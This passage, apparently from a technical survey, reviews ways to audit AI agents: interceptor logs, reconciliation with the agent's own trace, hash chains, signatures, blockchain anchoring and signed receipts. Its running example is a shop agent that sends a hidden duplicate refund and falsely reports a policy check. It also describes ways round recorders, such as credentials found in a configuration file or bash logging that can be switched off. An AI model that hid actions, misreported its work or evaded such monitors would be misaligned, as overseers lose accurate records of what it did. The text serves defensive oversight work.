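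In the opposite case, an agent answers a question about the weather in Tokyo with general climate information and never calls its weather tool. The reply may sound reasonable, but the agent's card implies live data, so AgentTrust gives the reply a zero. An agent that uses its declared weather tool for a question about hiking trails loses half its score for that request.

Red Hat gives no rates, so these examples don't show how common the failures are. AgentTrust could also miss failures because it learns which tools to expect from the agent's behaviour on ordinary requests. An agent that never called its weather tool would set a baseline of no calls. AgentTrust also ignores runs in which a tool returns an error, on the grounds that the error reflects the tool's reliability. Results from Kaynar and colleagues suggest that an auditor should keep those runs, because agents sometimes invent answers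 in them.

AgentTrust also relies on the trace being accurate, and a faulty agent may be able to corrupt a trace that its own process writes.

### A record that the agent cannot write to

Separate software can remedy this without cryptography by recording each action at a point that the agent has to pass through but cannot alter. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe a detailed design of this kind, which they developed at Oracle for agents that investigate faults in computer systems.

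The design begins with the Agent Execution Record, which the agent writes itself. For each step, the agent records why it chose the action, which tools it called, what it concluded from the result and how that changes its strategy. It also saves every version of its plan. In the main example, an agent investigating a database failure finds that one server has stopped accepting connections. It writes a second plan to examine that server, with a pointer to the step that prompted the change.

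Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent may invent its reasons after the fact. The tool calls don't have to depend on its word, however, and three recorders capture them separately:

- **The tool-protocol proxy** sits between the agent and its tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. The proxy passes each message through and copies the request and the reply to a log. The agent cannot tell the proxy from the real tool.
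- **The shell logger** runs before each command that the agent gives to the bash command shell. It saves the program's name, its arguments, the time and the process number.
- **The file watcher** notes when files in the agent's working directories appear, change or disappear. It can catch an agent that reports writing to one file but writes to another.

The agent can read these logs but not change them, and the machine that hosts the agent keeps them after the session ends.

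Each recorder misses some of the agent's activity. The file watcher does not record file reads. The shell logger saves a command before it runs, so it does not capture the result. If the agent runs a Python script, the log shows the script's name but not the network connections the script opens. Vispute and Kadam say that the agent cannot disable the shell logger, but bash normally lets a command switch off this kind of logging, so an operator should test that claim before relying on it.

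The recorder's position also matters, because a tool call can change after the model writes it and before it runs. In another of Gurram's experiments, the test software changed one argument of the model's first tool call at that point, for example by replacing London with Manchester. In 286 cases, a model succeeded without the change and failed with it. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those 157, the agent's own request had been correct.

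A recorder placed before London was changed to Manchester would have logged London and confirmed the agent's account, even though the tool received Manchester. A single recorder is therefore best placed as close to the service as possible, so that it logs what the tool receives. Keeping a copy from both the agent's side and the service's side also shows whether the agent or the software in between made the error.

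### Reconciling the two records

After each session, a program called the reconciler compares the agent's step records with the three logs. It produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1, along with these components:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | How many intercepted calls have a matching step in the agent's record, with separate figures for tools and shell commands |
| Tool match | Whether the agent named the tool that actually ran |
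| Fabrication rate | How many steps in the agent's record have no intercepted call |
| Hidden-call rate | How many intercepted calls the agent left out of its record |

The reconciler also checks whether the inputs the agent reported match those in its tool call. Vispute and Kadam say this check catches an error from their deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region while its tool call specified Ashburn. The agent had called the right tool, so a check of tool names alone would have missed the error. An auditor who saw only the agent's record would have believed that the agent had searched Montreal.

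Comparing the logs with the agent's account can also test some of its stated reasons. If an agent reports that it has ruled out a problem with the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, the logs should contain a lookup. A missing lookup would show that the account was wrong, though finding one would not prove that the agent had that reason in mind.

Vispute and Kadam have not yet published broad tests. They plan to measure average fidelity, the types of mismatch and whether longer investigations score lower. Their paper explains how to build the comparison and gives one convincing example, but it doesn't show how often the reconciler raises false alarms or misses errors.

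### Missing fields and undecidable rules

An independent recorder saves only the fields that its designer chose. Nian and colleagues turn the five questions of their audit into five conditions, or dimensions, that a record must meet. Applied to the refund, they look like this:

| Dimension | What the auditor needs | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Each relevant action, with enough detail to reconstruct it | Both refund requests, with their amounts |
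| Lifecycle coverage | The retries, approvals and handovers around the action | Whether the second refund followed a timeout |
| Policy checkability | Every field that a rule depends on | The order number and the price paid |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the component that acted back to whoever gave the instruction | The payment tool, the agent and the shop |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against changes to the record | Who could have edited the log |

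If a log names every tool that ran but records none of the inputs or results, it covers all the actions, but an auditor can't reconstruct any of them. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of actions in the log separately from the share of necessary fields it preserves for each action.

Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalizes the earlier example, in which a log had no field for approvals. It applies to rules that a program can check. If such a rule depends on a field that is missing from the records of every step that could help decide the rule, the result is undecidable. The proof is short, because a program needs every field the rule depends on to decide it, and the log lacks one. They say this is not a deep result, but it has practical consequences.

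The shop allows one refund per order. Suppose its log records the time and amount of each payment but no order number. If the log shows two refunds of 40 euros, they could belong to one order or to two, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule. A badly designed checker would search for two refunds with the same order number, find none and pass the agent. The correct result is "undecidable", and the shop should look for the order number elsewhere.

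The proposition is too strong for some rules with several conditions. A rule might require refunds to be below 100 euros and have a manager's approval. If the log shows a refund of 500 euros, the auditor can prove that the agent broke the rule, even if the log has no field for approvals. Without that field, though, the auditor can't confirm that a refund below 100 euros complied.

A missing log entry shows that an action did not happen only if the log records that kind of action. If a log records every file the agent opens and the policy file is not among them, the agent skipped the check. If the log does not record file reads at all, the auditor cannot tell whether it did. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of lifecycle coverage does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software could mark the start and end of each phase, but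 they leave the problem open.

Before the agent starts work, an owner can find many of these gaps by comparing the fields each rule requires with the fields the recorder saves.

Nian and colleagues argue that most public agent software is far from ready for such audits. They cite results from Agent Audit, a code security scanner that some of them built. It reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. Such a tool could let an agent run commands that its recorders do not capture.

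The scan supports the claim that these projects have security problems, but it is only indirect evidence about whether their actions can be audited, because it looked for security flaws and did not test any logs. The count of findings may also include many false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

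### When the log is lost

Sometimes no log reaches the auditor, for example because someone has copied an agent's output into a report or a support ticket. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes a way to recover part of the missing information. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with a register of the keys can later test which agent's pattern fits each passage and find where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

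Nian and colleagues report that, in tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped the true ones by 81–84%. In a separate test that removed all the agents' names, the method attributed text correctly in only 21–24% of cases, while other methods reached at most about 4%. The first results are promising, but the accuracy without names is too low for an auditor to assign blame.

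The method also recovers only authorship, so it might show which agent wrote the customer's email but not how many refunds the payment service received. The operator has to install it before the agents write anything, and the auditor has to trust whoever keeps the keys. Nian and colleagues accept a more general limit, which is that no later analysis can restore a field that was never recorded and left no trace in anything that survives.

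### The refund example with an interceptor

Suppose the operator installs the three recorders around the shop's agent, which reaches the order system, the payment service and the mail server through the tool-protocol proxy. The auditor can now compare two records:

| Interceptor's log | Agent's own trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order read | Order read | Match |
| No request to read the policy file | No entry | Step skipped |
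| Refund of 40 euros | Refund of 40 euros | Match |
| Refund of 40 euros | No entry | Hidden call |
| Email sent | Email sent | Match |

The agent recorded three of the four intercepted calls, so coverage is 75%. If the hidden-call rate is the share of intercepted calls that the agent left out, it is 25%. The agent's trace contains no invented steps, and the tools and inputs match for the three calls that appear in both records.

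The reconciler catches the second refund only if it pairs each call with a different step in the agent's trace. If it only checks whether the trace contains a 40-euro refund, the single step will match both payments and hide the error. In a session with 59 calls, one missing refund would still leave the coverage score at 98%, so the auditor should read the unmatched entries and not rely on the score.

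The skipped policy check is harder to detect because neither the agent's trace nor the interceptor's log has an entry for it. The false claim appears in the agent's final message, which the audit agent has to compare with the log separately. The file watcher doesn't record reads, so it can't show whether the agent read the policy file. If the agent can open files only through the proxy or a logged shell command, and neither log shows a request for the policy file, the agent did not read it. If a script could have opened the file without being logged, the result is undecidable.

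The proxy also saved the payment service's replies, which show whether the agent sent the second request after a timeout or after a confirmation.

The recorders stop the agent from changing the log, but they don't stop the operator, which installed them and controls the machine that stores their output. An employee of the operator could delete the record of the second refund, and the reconciler would then report full coverage. A shop that trusts its operator and doubts only the agent may accept that risk. But if the shop and the operator disagree about who should pay for the extra 40 euros, the log comes from one of the parties to the dispute.

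## What signed logs prove when the operator holds the key

Suppose an employee of the operator wants to remove the second refund from the interceptor's log before the shop's auditor reads it. In an ordinary log file, the employee can delete the line and leave no trace. Hash chains, signatures and outside anchors make this harder, but how much they help the shop depends on whether the employee also holds the key that protects the log.

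### A three-entry hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. For a record r_i and a hash function H, the rule is

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

where || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins from an agreed starting value, here 0000. The last three entries of the interceptor's log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

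| Entry | Record | Data that goes into the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of 40 euros | 0000 and record 1 | 5c1e |
| 2 | Refund of 40 euros | 5c1e and record 2 | a907 |
| 3 | Email sent | a907 and record 3 | 3fd2 |

The auditor checks the log by recomputing each hash from the top. If the employee changes entry 2 to a refund of 0 euros, its recomputed hash no longer matches a907. If the employee also replaces a907 with the new hash, the check fails at entry 3, because its hash, 3fd2, was computed from a907. Deleting entry 2 also makes the check fail at entry 3, because the auditor would then compute that entry's hash from 5c1e.

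The employee can delete entries from the end of the log without breaking the hash chain. If entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries still pass the check, and the same would be true if the last entry were a second refund. If the second refund is earlier in the log, the employee can delete it and recompute every later hash, because the hash formula is public. The chain also preserves any entry that was already false when the logging software wrote it.

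Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested the first two weaknesses on a log of 10,000 events. They edited and deleted events at ten positions, and a chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the last event in the log. They also made ten forks, in which a second recorder writes a different history from some point onwards. The chain exposed none of these because each version was internally consistent.

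A chain also protects only the data that goes into the hash. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a log format whose hashes cover the tool's name, the cost of the action, the time and some identifiers, but not the action's inputs or outputs. Stone writes that a change to any field is detectable, but these hashes would not reveal a change to the inputs or outputs. A refund's amount would normally be among the inputs, so the employee could change 40 euros to 4 there and every hash would still match. An owner choosing a log format should check which fields its hashes cover.

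### Shared keys and signatures

A secret key stops anyone who doesn't hold it from rewriting the chain. But with an HMAC, the shop would need the operator's key to check the log. If the shop then produced a log with two refunds, the operator could reply that the shop had added the second. An HMAC works well when the same party writes and checks the log, such as an operator that wants to protect its records from a faulty agent.

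With a public-key signature, the shop can check the log but not forge it. A signed log that shows two refunds is therefore strong evidence against the operator. If the log shows only one, it is much weaker evidence in the operator's favour, because the operator could have removed an entry, recomputed the hashes and signed the log again.

The shop gains more if it receives a signed copy soon after each session. If the operator later produces a different signed version of the same session, the shop can use the two signatures to show that the operator changed its account.

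The shop also has to know whose key it is checking. In Stone's format, the public key travels in the same file as the log, and no third party vouches for it. Anyone who intercepts the file could rewrite the log, sign it with a new key and enclose that key instead. The shop should get the operator's public key separately, before the agent starts work.

### The integrity scale

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

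| Level | Protection | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds each one |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Signatures on entries or batches let a third party verify them without relying on the original system |

The scale is useful for comparing log formats, but it leaves out who holds the key and who runs the storage. A log that the operator signs on its own machines reaches level 3, even though the operator can rewrite it. In a dispute with the operator, a level 1 log at an outside storage company might protect the shop better, if the operator cannot delete entries there.

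### Anchoring a log outside the operator's control

To anchor a log, the operator gives a hash of it to an outside party, who keeps the hash. Any version of the log the operator later produces has to match it. In the three-entry example, the operator would only need to send 3fd2 to the shop at the end of the session. Cutting or rewriting entries would then change the final hash, even if the operator signed the new version correctly.

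The Agent Flight Recorder does this on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily change. It works in four steps:

1. The recorder intercepts each tool call, writes it as an event and adds it to a hash chain.
2. After a set number of events, such as 100, it combines their hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root.
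3. It combines this root, M_t, with the result from the previous batch, using the rule `R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})`. Removing a whole batch would therefore leave a visible gap.
4. It writes R_t, which is 32 bytes long, to the blockchain. The events themselves stay with the operator.

The Merkle tree lets an auditor check one event without seeing the other 99. The operator supplies the event's record and seven hashes from the tree, and the auditor uses them to recompute the root. The operator can also encrypt each event's content under its own key and give the auditor only the keys for the events under investigation.

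Bindschaedler and colleagues used anchoring to detect every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in their tests, with no false alarms. This result follows from the design, since changing a batch changes its root. The tests confirm that the software works, but they provide little evidence about attacks on the recorder itself.

Each layer deals with a different kind of change:

| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With the operator's signature | With an outside anchor as well |
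|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits or deletes a middle entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone without the key rewrites the log | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone without the key cuts off the end | Not exposed | Exposed if the log should end with a signed closing entry | Exposed if the anchor covers the missing entries |
| The key holder rewrites the log or cuts off the end | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed if the anchor covers the original entries |
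| The software writes a false entry | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| The software never records the action | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the agent's machine at some moment. Their system protects entries written before then, but they say that nobody can trust entries written afterwards. If the operator is dishonest from the start, there is no honest period to protect, and anchoring only stops the operator from changing its account later.

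Anchoring can still be valuable because people often have no reason to falsify a log until someone complains. The shop might notice the extra 40 euros a week later, when it reads its payment service statement. By then an anchor would cover the session, and the employee could no longer remove the refund from the log without detection. Anchoring would not help if the operator's software had merged repeated refunds into one entry from the beginning.

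The operator can also rewrite events that it has not yet anchored. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, it has up to 100 seconds to rewrite them. It could deliberately delay the anchors, so someone outside has to check that they arrive on time. The shop should also learn in advance which blockchain account the operator uses. Otherwise the operator could anchor two versions of the log under two accounts and later choose which one to show.

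An anchor doesn't preserve the log's content either. If the operator loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the blockchain shows only that a log existed. The shop should keep its own copy, which can be encrypted.

A hash can be anchored without a blockchain. A timestamping authority can sign it along with the time of receipt, or a transparency log can publish it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth its cost when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance, and that the alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when they have, though they did not test the alternatives. The shop and the operator already have a contract, so they can name a timestamping authority in it and probably don't need a blockchain.

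The design also doesn't record the agent's stated plan, which an audit agent needs. Each event has eight fields, including the policy check, any human approval, the action and its effects. The "intent" field holds the tool call that the model proposed, and the designers deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. To compare the actions with the plan, an auditor needs the operator to record the plan and its revisions as well, ideally in the same chain so that their order is fixed.

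### Proof of Execution

Anchoring protects entries that exist. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, also try to make sure that every action produces an entry. They divide the work among four components:

- The planner, usually a language model, proposes an action.
- The gateway compares the proposal with a contract, which is a machine-readable intent specification with an expiry date. It then signs a decision to allow or deny the action.
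- The effector carries out the allowed actions. It alone holds the credentials needed to change anything.
- The recorder signs each event and links it to the previous one by hash.

In the refund example, the effector would hold the shop's credentials for the payment service. Before each payment, it would have to send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. The log would then contain both refunds, whatever the agent wrote in its own trace. This depends on the agent having no access to the credentials. If it found a copy in a configuration file, it could pay the customer without leaving an entry in the log.

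The design ties authorisation, action, effect and replay together in one object with three parts: the contract, the record of events and a replay context. The replay context holds what someone would need to run the session again, such as software versions, random seeds and saved tool replies. A checking program accepts the run if the record is well formed and meets five conditions:

1. The gateway authorised the run under a contract that was in force.
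2. A signed decision allowed each action that had an effect, and came before it.
3. No recorded effect followed a denial.
4. The events are in order, with matching hashes and valid signatures.
5. The hash stored with each event matches the saved replay context.

Both refunds could meet all five. If the contract allowed the agent to issue refunds but set no limit per order, the gateway would approve both. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract permits harmful actions, the records of those actions will still be valid.

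They also prove a limit on how often the checking program can be fooled. The probability that an attacker gets it to accept a run that breaks one of the design's guarantees is at most

`negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock`

The negligible term covers forged signatures and hash collisions. The other three terms are the probabilities that the record omits an effect, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. These depend on how well the operator manages its credentials, software and clocks, and no cryptographic method makes them small.

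The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder's signing key. That is reasonable if the suspect is the agent, but not if it is the operator, who runs both components. The operator could invent a run, sign the gateway's decisions and the recorder's events, and pass all five conditions. The final certificate would not help, since the operator could sign that with the gateway's key too.

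Replaying the session would not expose the invention either, because the program reads the saved reply from the payment service instead of contacting the service again. A successful replay shows that the record is internally consistent, but an invented record can be internally consistent too.

Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one machine. They replaced, reordered and deleted events, and made the effector act without the gateway's approval, running each type of attack 10,000 times. The checking program rejected every altered record and accepted every unaltered one. They say this result follows from the construction and confirms that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. They did not test a stolen key or an operator working against its own customer.

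### What it costs to record and sign

Three measurements give an idea of the delay, though each covers different work:

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event, with hashing and batching | 47.6 microseconds (median) |
| Proof of Execution | The gateway's decision, the recorder's seal and related work for one run | About 2.7 milliseconds (mean) |
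| Aegis, which Nian and colleagues report on | Reading the tool call's contents, a network round trip, a risk check and a policy check | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |

Aegis is a firewall that intercepts tool calls before they run. The median time for 1,000 consecutive interceptions was 8.3 milliseconds, with 5% taking more than 14.7 milliseconds and 1% more than 23.1. Aegis also writes signed, hash-chained records, but Nian and colleagues don't list signing among the steps in this measurement, so the figure is the time taken to check a call, not to sign a record. They compare it with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond.

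The Agent Flight Recorder's timings suggest that hashing accounts for very little of the delay. Recording each event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, so the system added about 27. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 48-microsecond total as the added time. Each event also took up 512 bytes instead of 272. These figures come mainly from simulated workloads, but a check on 38 events from real coding runs also found only a small increase.

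In Proof of Execution, the delay stayed roughly constant as the work grew, so it added 66% to the time for a single short action but only 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel ones. A typical record of eight events is about 1.1 kilobytes when compressed. Saved tool replies take additional space, and could make the total ten to a hundred times larger for an agent that reads long documents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures assume batches of 100 events and an ether price of $2,500. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees, so actual costs will vary. Batches of 10 events would raise the cost on the secondary network to $22.95 and cut the unprotected period from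 100 seconds to 10.

Signing and anchoring logs is cheap enough that an operator has little reason not to do it. The organisational work is harder, because someone has to keep the keys safe, store the content and check that the anchors arrive.

### Internet-Drafts on agent audit records

Several people have proposed common formats for these logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which individuals can submit without the IETF's endorsement and which expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. Following one of these drafts does not make a product compliant with an IETF standard.

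*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) covers log entries in the most detail. It links entries with a hash chain and makes signatures optional. The first version specifies that any signature be made with the agent's own private key. A faulty agent with access to that key could sign false entries, so an operator should keep the key in separate software.

The second version, from August, adds a field for whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif's reason is that a denial logged only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry before any action that changes outside data. An operator could still write the entry after the action and label it as written before. The draft forbids this, but a hash chain can't reveal it, so the draft allows a timestamp from an outside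 authority.

Sharif's format protects privacy by storing a hash of a tool call's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. An audit agent can't read the amount of a refund from a hash, so it needs to get the original parameters from somewhere else. It can then use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the software logged.

Other drafts move the signature or the log away from the agent. In *AGTP-LOG*, Hood (2026) describes a log of events in an agent's lifecycle, such as its creation and the withdrawal of its identity. The platform that issued the identity signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge them, but an operator that also runs the platform could. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) objects to operator-controlled logs because the operator can change them, and proposes that an independent party hold signed records of completed runs.

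*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has the user, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records, linked by a shared identifier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can supply useful data but can't give a third party evidence that nobody can later deny. For conversations between users and agents, they suggest a format by Birkholz and Heldt (2026), whose February working copy accepted both signed and unsigned records.

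The architecture's designers acknowledge that it doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator that colludes with everyone else who keeps records. It helps the shop most when the payment service is independent and willing to keep its own record.

The versions discussed here had the following status on 7 October 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | A portable file with a session's log and signature | Version 00 lapsed in September |
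| Sharif | A format for log entries | Version 01 runs until 19 February 2027 |
| Hood | A log of agent identity events | Version 02 runs until 27 November 2026 |
| Emirdag | Independently held records of agent runs | Version 00 runs until 15 October 2026 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | An architecture that links records from several parties | Version 00 runs until 19 November 2026 |

### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

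A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. It can produce a signed hash of the program running inside it, which an outsider can compare with the hash of a published version. If the recorder and its key were in an enclave, the operator could no longer sign whatever it liked. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the tool gateway in an enclave to make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built this.

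An enclave can show which program ran, but not that the program's statements are true. If the shop's agent ran in one, the hardware would confirm that the expected software was running even while the agent sent the second refund and left that refund out of its trace.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular computation produced a result without revealing the private data behind it. For a language model, it could show that a particular model produced an output from a given input, while keeping the model's weights (its learned numerical settings) secret. The shop could then confirm that the agreed model wrote that everything went to plan, but the proof would be valid even though that statement is false.

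*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses how ready these methods are, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026. None of the four offered API access to models running in enclaves, although Google and Amazon sold enclaves as general infrastructure. Ansari expects this could change within two to three years. None offered zero-knowledge proofs, which for the largest models take orders of magnitude more time and computing than is commercially viable. Ansari estimates that they are roughly five to ten years away.

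### What model providers sign

Model providers already sign some outputs. According to Ansari, Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks Claude produces in extended-thinking mode. When an application sends a block back with its next request, Anthropic's API can check that Claude wrote it. Google does the same for Gemini 3, and its signatures also cover the model's tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

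OpenAI can force a tool call to fit a declared format but does not sign it. Amazon's Bedrock, which gives access to models from several companies, keeps audit logs but does not sign each call. None of the four issues a certificate that ties a final output to the input and the model that produced it.

Ansari rates the signing of tool calls as deployable now, because two companies already have products that do it. A second rater, who checked seven of the study's twenty mechanisms, rated it one step lower. Ansari also describes a stronger form, which no provider offers, that would let a third party verify where a tool call came from. The current signatures only let a provider recognise its own output, so the shop could not use them to prove anything to a court.

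The stronger form would be useful to an auditor because the operator normally doesn't control the model provider. If the shop could verify Google's signature on two refund requests, the operator could not claim that the model had asked for only one. But the signature would cover only the request. The operator's software could still block or change the call before it reached the payment service, as Gurram's software did when it replaced London with Manchester. The payment service, not the model provider, has a record of how many refunds the customer received.

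## Audit agents that check claims against signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record of one action, usually with the time and hashes of the action's input and output. If the operator's software signs a receipt for each of the shop agent's tool calls, the auditor can confirm that the log contains two refund receipts and that nobody without the key has changed them. The audit agent still has to interpret the receipts to work out that the order should have had only one refund and that the final message left out the second.

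### Receipts that hold only hashes

If a receipt holds only hashes, the auditor also needs the original request and reply to check against it, as with Sharif's log format. A mismatch means either that someone changed the data or that the signer and the auditor formatted it differently, since "40" and "40.00" have different hashes. They therefore have to agree on an exact format in advance.

An auditor can learn some things from hashes alone. If the agent sent the payment service two identical requests, their input hashes match, so the auditor can tell that the request was repeated. This doesn't work if each request includes a unique number or timestamp. An auditor who knows the format and the order number can also guess the amount by hashing requests for likely amounts, such as 40 or 80 euros, and checking which hash matches. Outsiders can do the same, so a plain hash is poor protection for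 predictable data.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes one way to give the auditor the original evidence. The system encrypts the evidence and stores it alongside a chain of signed receipts, and the auditor has a key to decrypt it.

Once the audit agent has the originals, it can start with the claims that a program can check. In the procedure from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program checks which tools the audited agent called, in what order, and what values the system held afterwards. Only claims that need interpretation go to a separate checker, which decides whether the evidence supports them. The program confirms that the agent called a tool by looking at the log entries cited for that claim, but it searches every recorded call to confirm that the agent never called a tool.

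### Gupta's design, step by step

Gupta's Verifiability-First design, from December 2025, joins signed receipts and audit agents in one system. For the shop's agent, it would work like this:

1. The shop writes the intent specification, for example with a ban on paying into new accounts, a limit of one refund per order and extra checks on any refund above 100 euros.
2. The agent calls a tool through a wrapper. The wrapper hashes the input, forwards the call and hashes the reply.
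3. A separate program called the Verifier Stack signs the result with its private RSA key (RSA is a common public-key signature method). The signed receipt goes into a log.
4. Several audit agents read the log while the agent continues to work, and give its behaviour a score.
5. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can challenge the agent to explain itself.
6. A controller can block the agent's tools, pause it or switch it to a restricted mode.

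Each receipt has six parts:

`R_i = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t_i, σ_VS⟩`

Each signed receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and the reply, the time, and the Verifier Stack's signature. The Verifier Stack rejects any action that uses an undeclared tool or bypasses the wrapper. Gupta concludes that the agent cannot act undetected, but this is true only if the agent can reach its tools only through the wrapper.

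The audit agents combine three kinds of check. Fixed rules apply the constraints in the specification, such as a ban on certain tools. A statistical classifier, trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, looks for subtler changes. A semantic check looks for contradictions between the agent's goals and its explanations, tool calls and outputs. Gupta expects the combined checks to have fewer shared blind spots than a single checker. Similarly, Agent GPA's six narrow judges caught more errors than one broad judge.

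The system weights the three results and combines them into a single number, the alignment score.

In Gupta's formula, each check takes only the receipts signed so far as input. Each receipt contains only a tool name, a time and some hashes, so if the formula is taken literally, the semantic check has almost nothing to interpret. Gupta also says the audit agents read the agent's outputs, so a working version would have to supply those separately.

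A weighted score can also hide a clear violation. Suppose the three checks have equal weight and the threshold is 0.5. If the double refund scores 0 on the rules but 0.9 on each of the other two, the weighted score is 0.6 and there is no alert. It would be safer to let a broken rule raise an alert on its own.

In a challenge, the agent has to explain why it took an action and how the action serves its goals. The system signs the explanation and compares it with the receipts. The signature stops the agent from changing its explanation later, but doesn't make the explanation true. For example, the shop's agent might explain that it sent the second refund because the first request had timed out. The audit agent can show that this is false by comparing the explanation with a saved reply that confirms the first payment, if the reply's hash matches the one in the signed receipt.

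### Gupta's results

Gupta tested the design over 150 episodes with fairly small language models (7 to 13 billion parameters). The agents could search, run code and edit files.

| System | Mean time to detect a violation | Mean time from detection to fix | Attribution confidence | False positive rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 s | 18.9 s | 0.62 | 15% | 0.58 |
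| Simple log monitoring | 21.8 s | 11.3 s | 0.73 | 12% | 0.69 |
| Full design | 11.9 s | 9.2 s | 0.85 | 9% | 0.72 |

Attribution confidence is the share of episodes in which the signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of what the agent did. In about 15% of episodes they did not, which is hard to reconcile with a design meant to produce a receipt for every action.

Gupta also removed one component at a time:

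| Component removed | Detection time | Attribution confidence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit agents | 9.8 s slower | 0.14 lower | 0.11 lower |
| Signed receipts | 13.4 s slower | 0.21 lower | 0.17 lower |
| Challenge to the agent | 7.1 s slower | 0.10 lower | 0.09 lower |

These results suggest that the audit agents and the receipts both contribute, and that the receipts contribute more. Without the audit agents, detection would take 21.7 seconds, almost exactly as long as simple log monitoring.

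However, the figures in the paper's text don't match those in its tables. In the text, Gupta reports a 12.4% cut in detection time compared with log monitoring, but the table's figures give a cut of about 45%. The text gives a false positive rate under 7% and a remediation time of about 6 seconds, while the table gives 9% and 9.2 seconds. The attribution confidence for log monitoring also differs slightly, at 0.74 in the text and 0.73 in the table.

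The overall score is also puzzling. Without the signed receipts, it would fall to 0.55, below the 0.58 for having no verifier, even though detection would still be about 10 seconds faster than with no verifier. A more serious problem is that none of the measures is the share of violations caught, so a system could score well on detection speed and still miss most violations. The results are best read as early support for the design, and the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

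Even if the reported times are right, detection and remediation are too slow for payments. Together they took about 21 seconds on average, and the shop's agent could send a second refund well within that time. Pausing the agent afterwards would not bring the money back. The wrapper would have to hold each payment call until a check had passed, as the gateway does in Rhodes and Kang's design.

### Who holds the key

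Figuera calls this design "structural rather than cryptographic", although the Verifier Stack signs every action that passes through the wrapper.

In Figuera's design, the service that the agent called holds the signing key. Gupta instead runs the Verifier Stack as a local service next to the agent, so whoever runs the agent normally controls the key. This difference matters because the operator then signs the receipts, which makes them as weak against a dishonest operator as any other log the operator signs.

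Figuera also sees the two designs as complementary, because audit agents could use receipts from outside services as their ground truth. The agents would work the same way, but the operator could no longer forge the records they read.

### NabaOS

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a second design, NabaOS, which has had a larger test than the first. NabaOS runs personal AI agents and checks each statement in an agent's reply against receipts for the agent's tool calls. The language model only requests a call. The runtime (the software that runs the agent) carries it out, creates a receipt, and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier.

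Besides hashes, these receipts record how many results the tool returned and facts from its output, such as a sender's name or a price. Someone has to decide which facts to extract for each tool. For a payment service, the obvious choices are the amount and the order number.

The runtime protects each receipt with an HMAC. Basu prints this formula:

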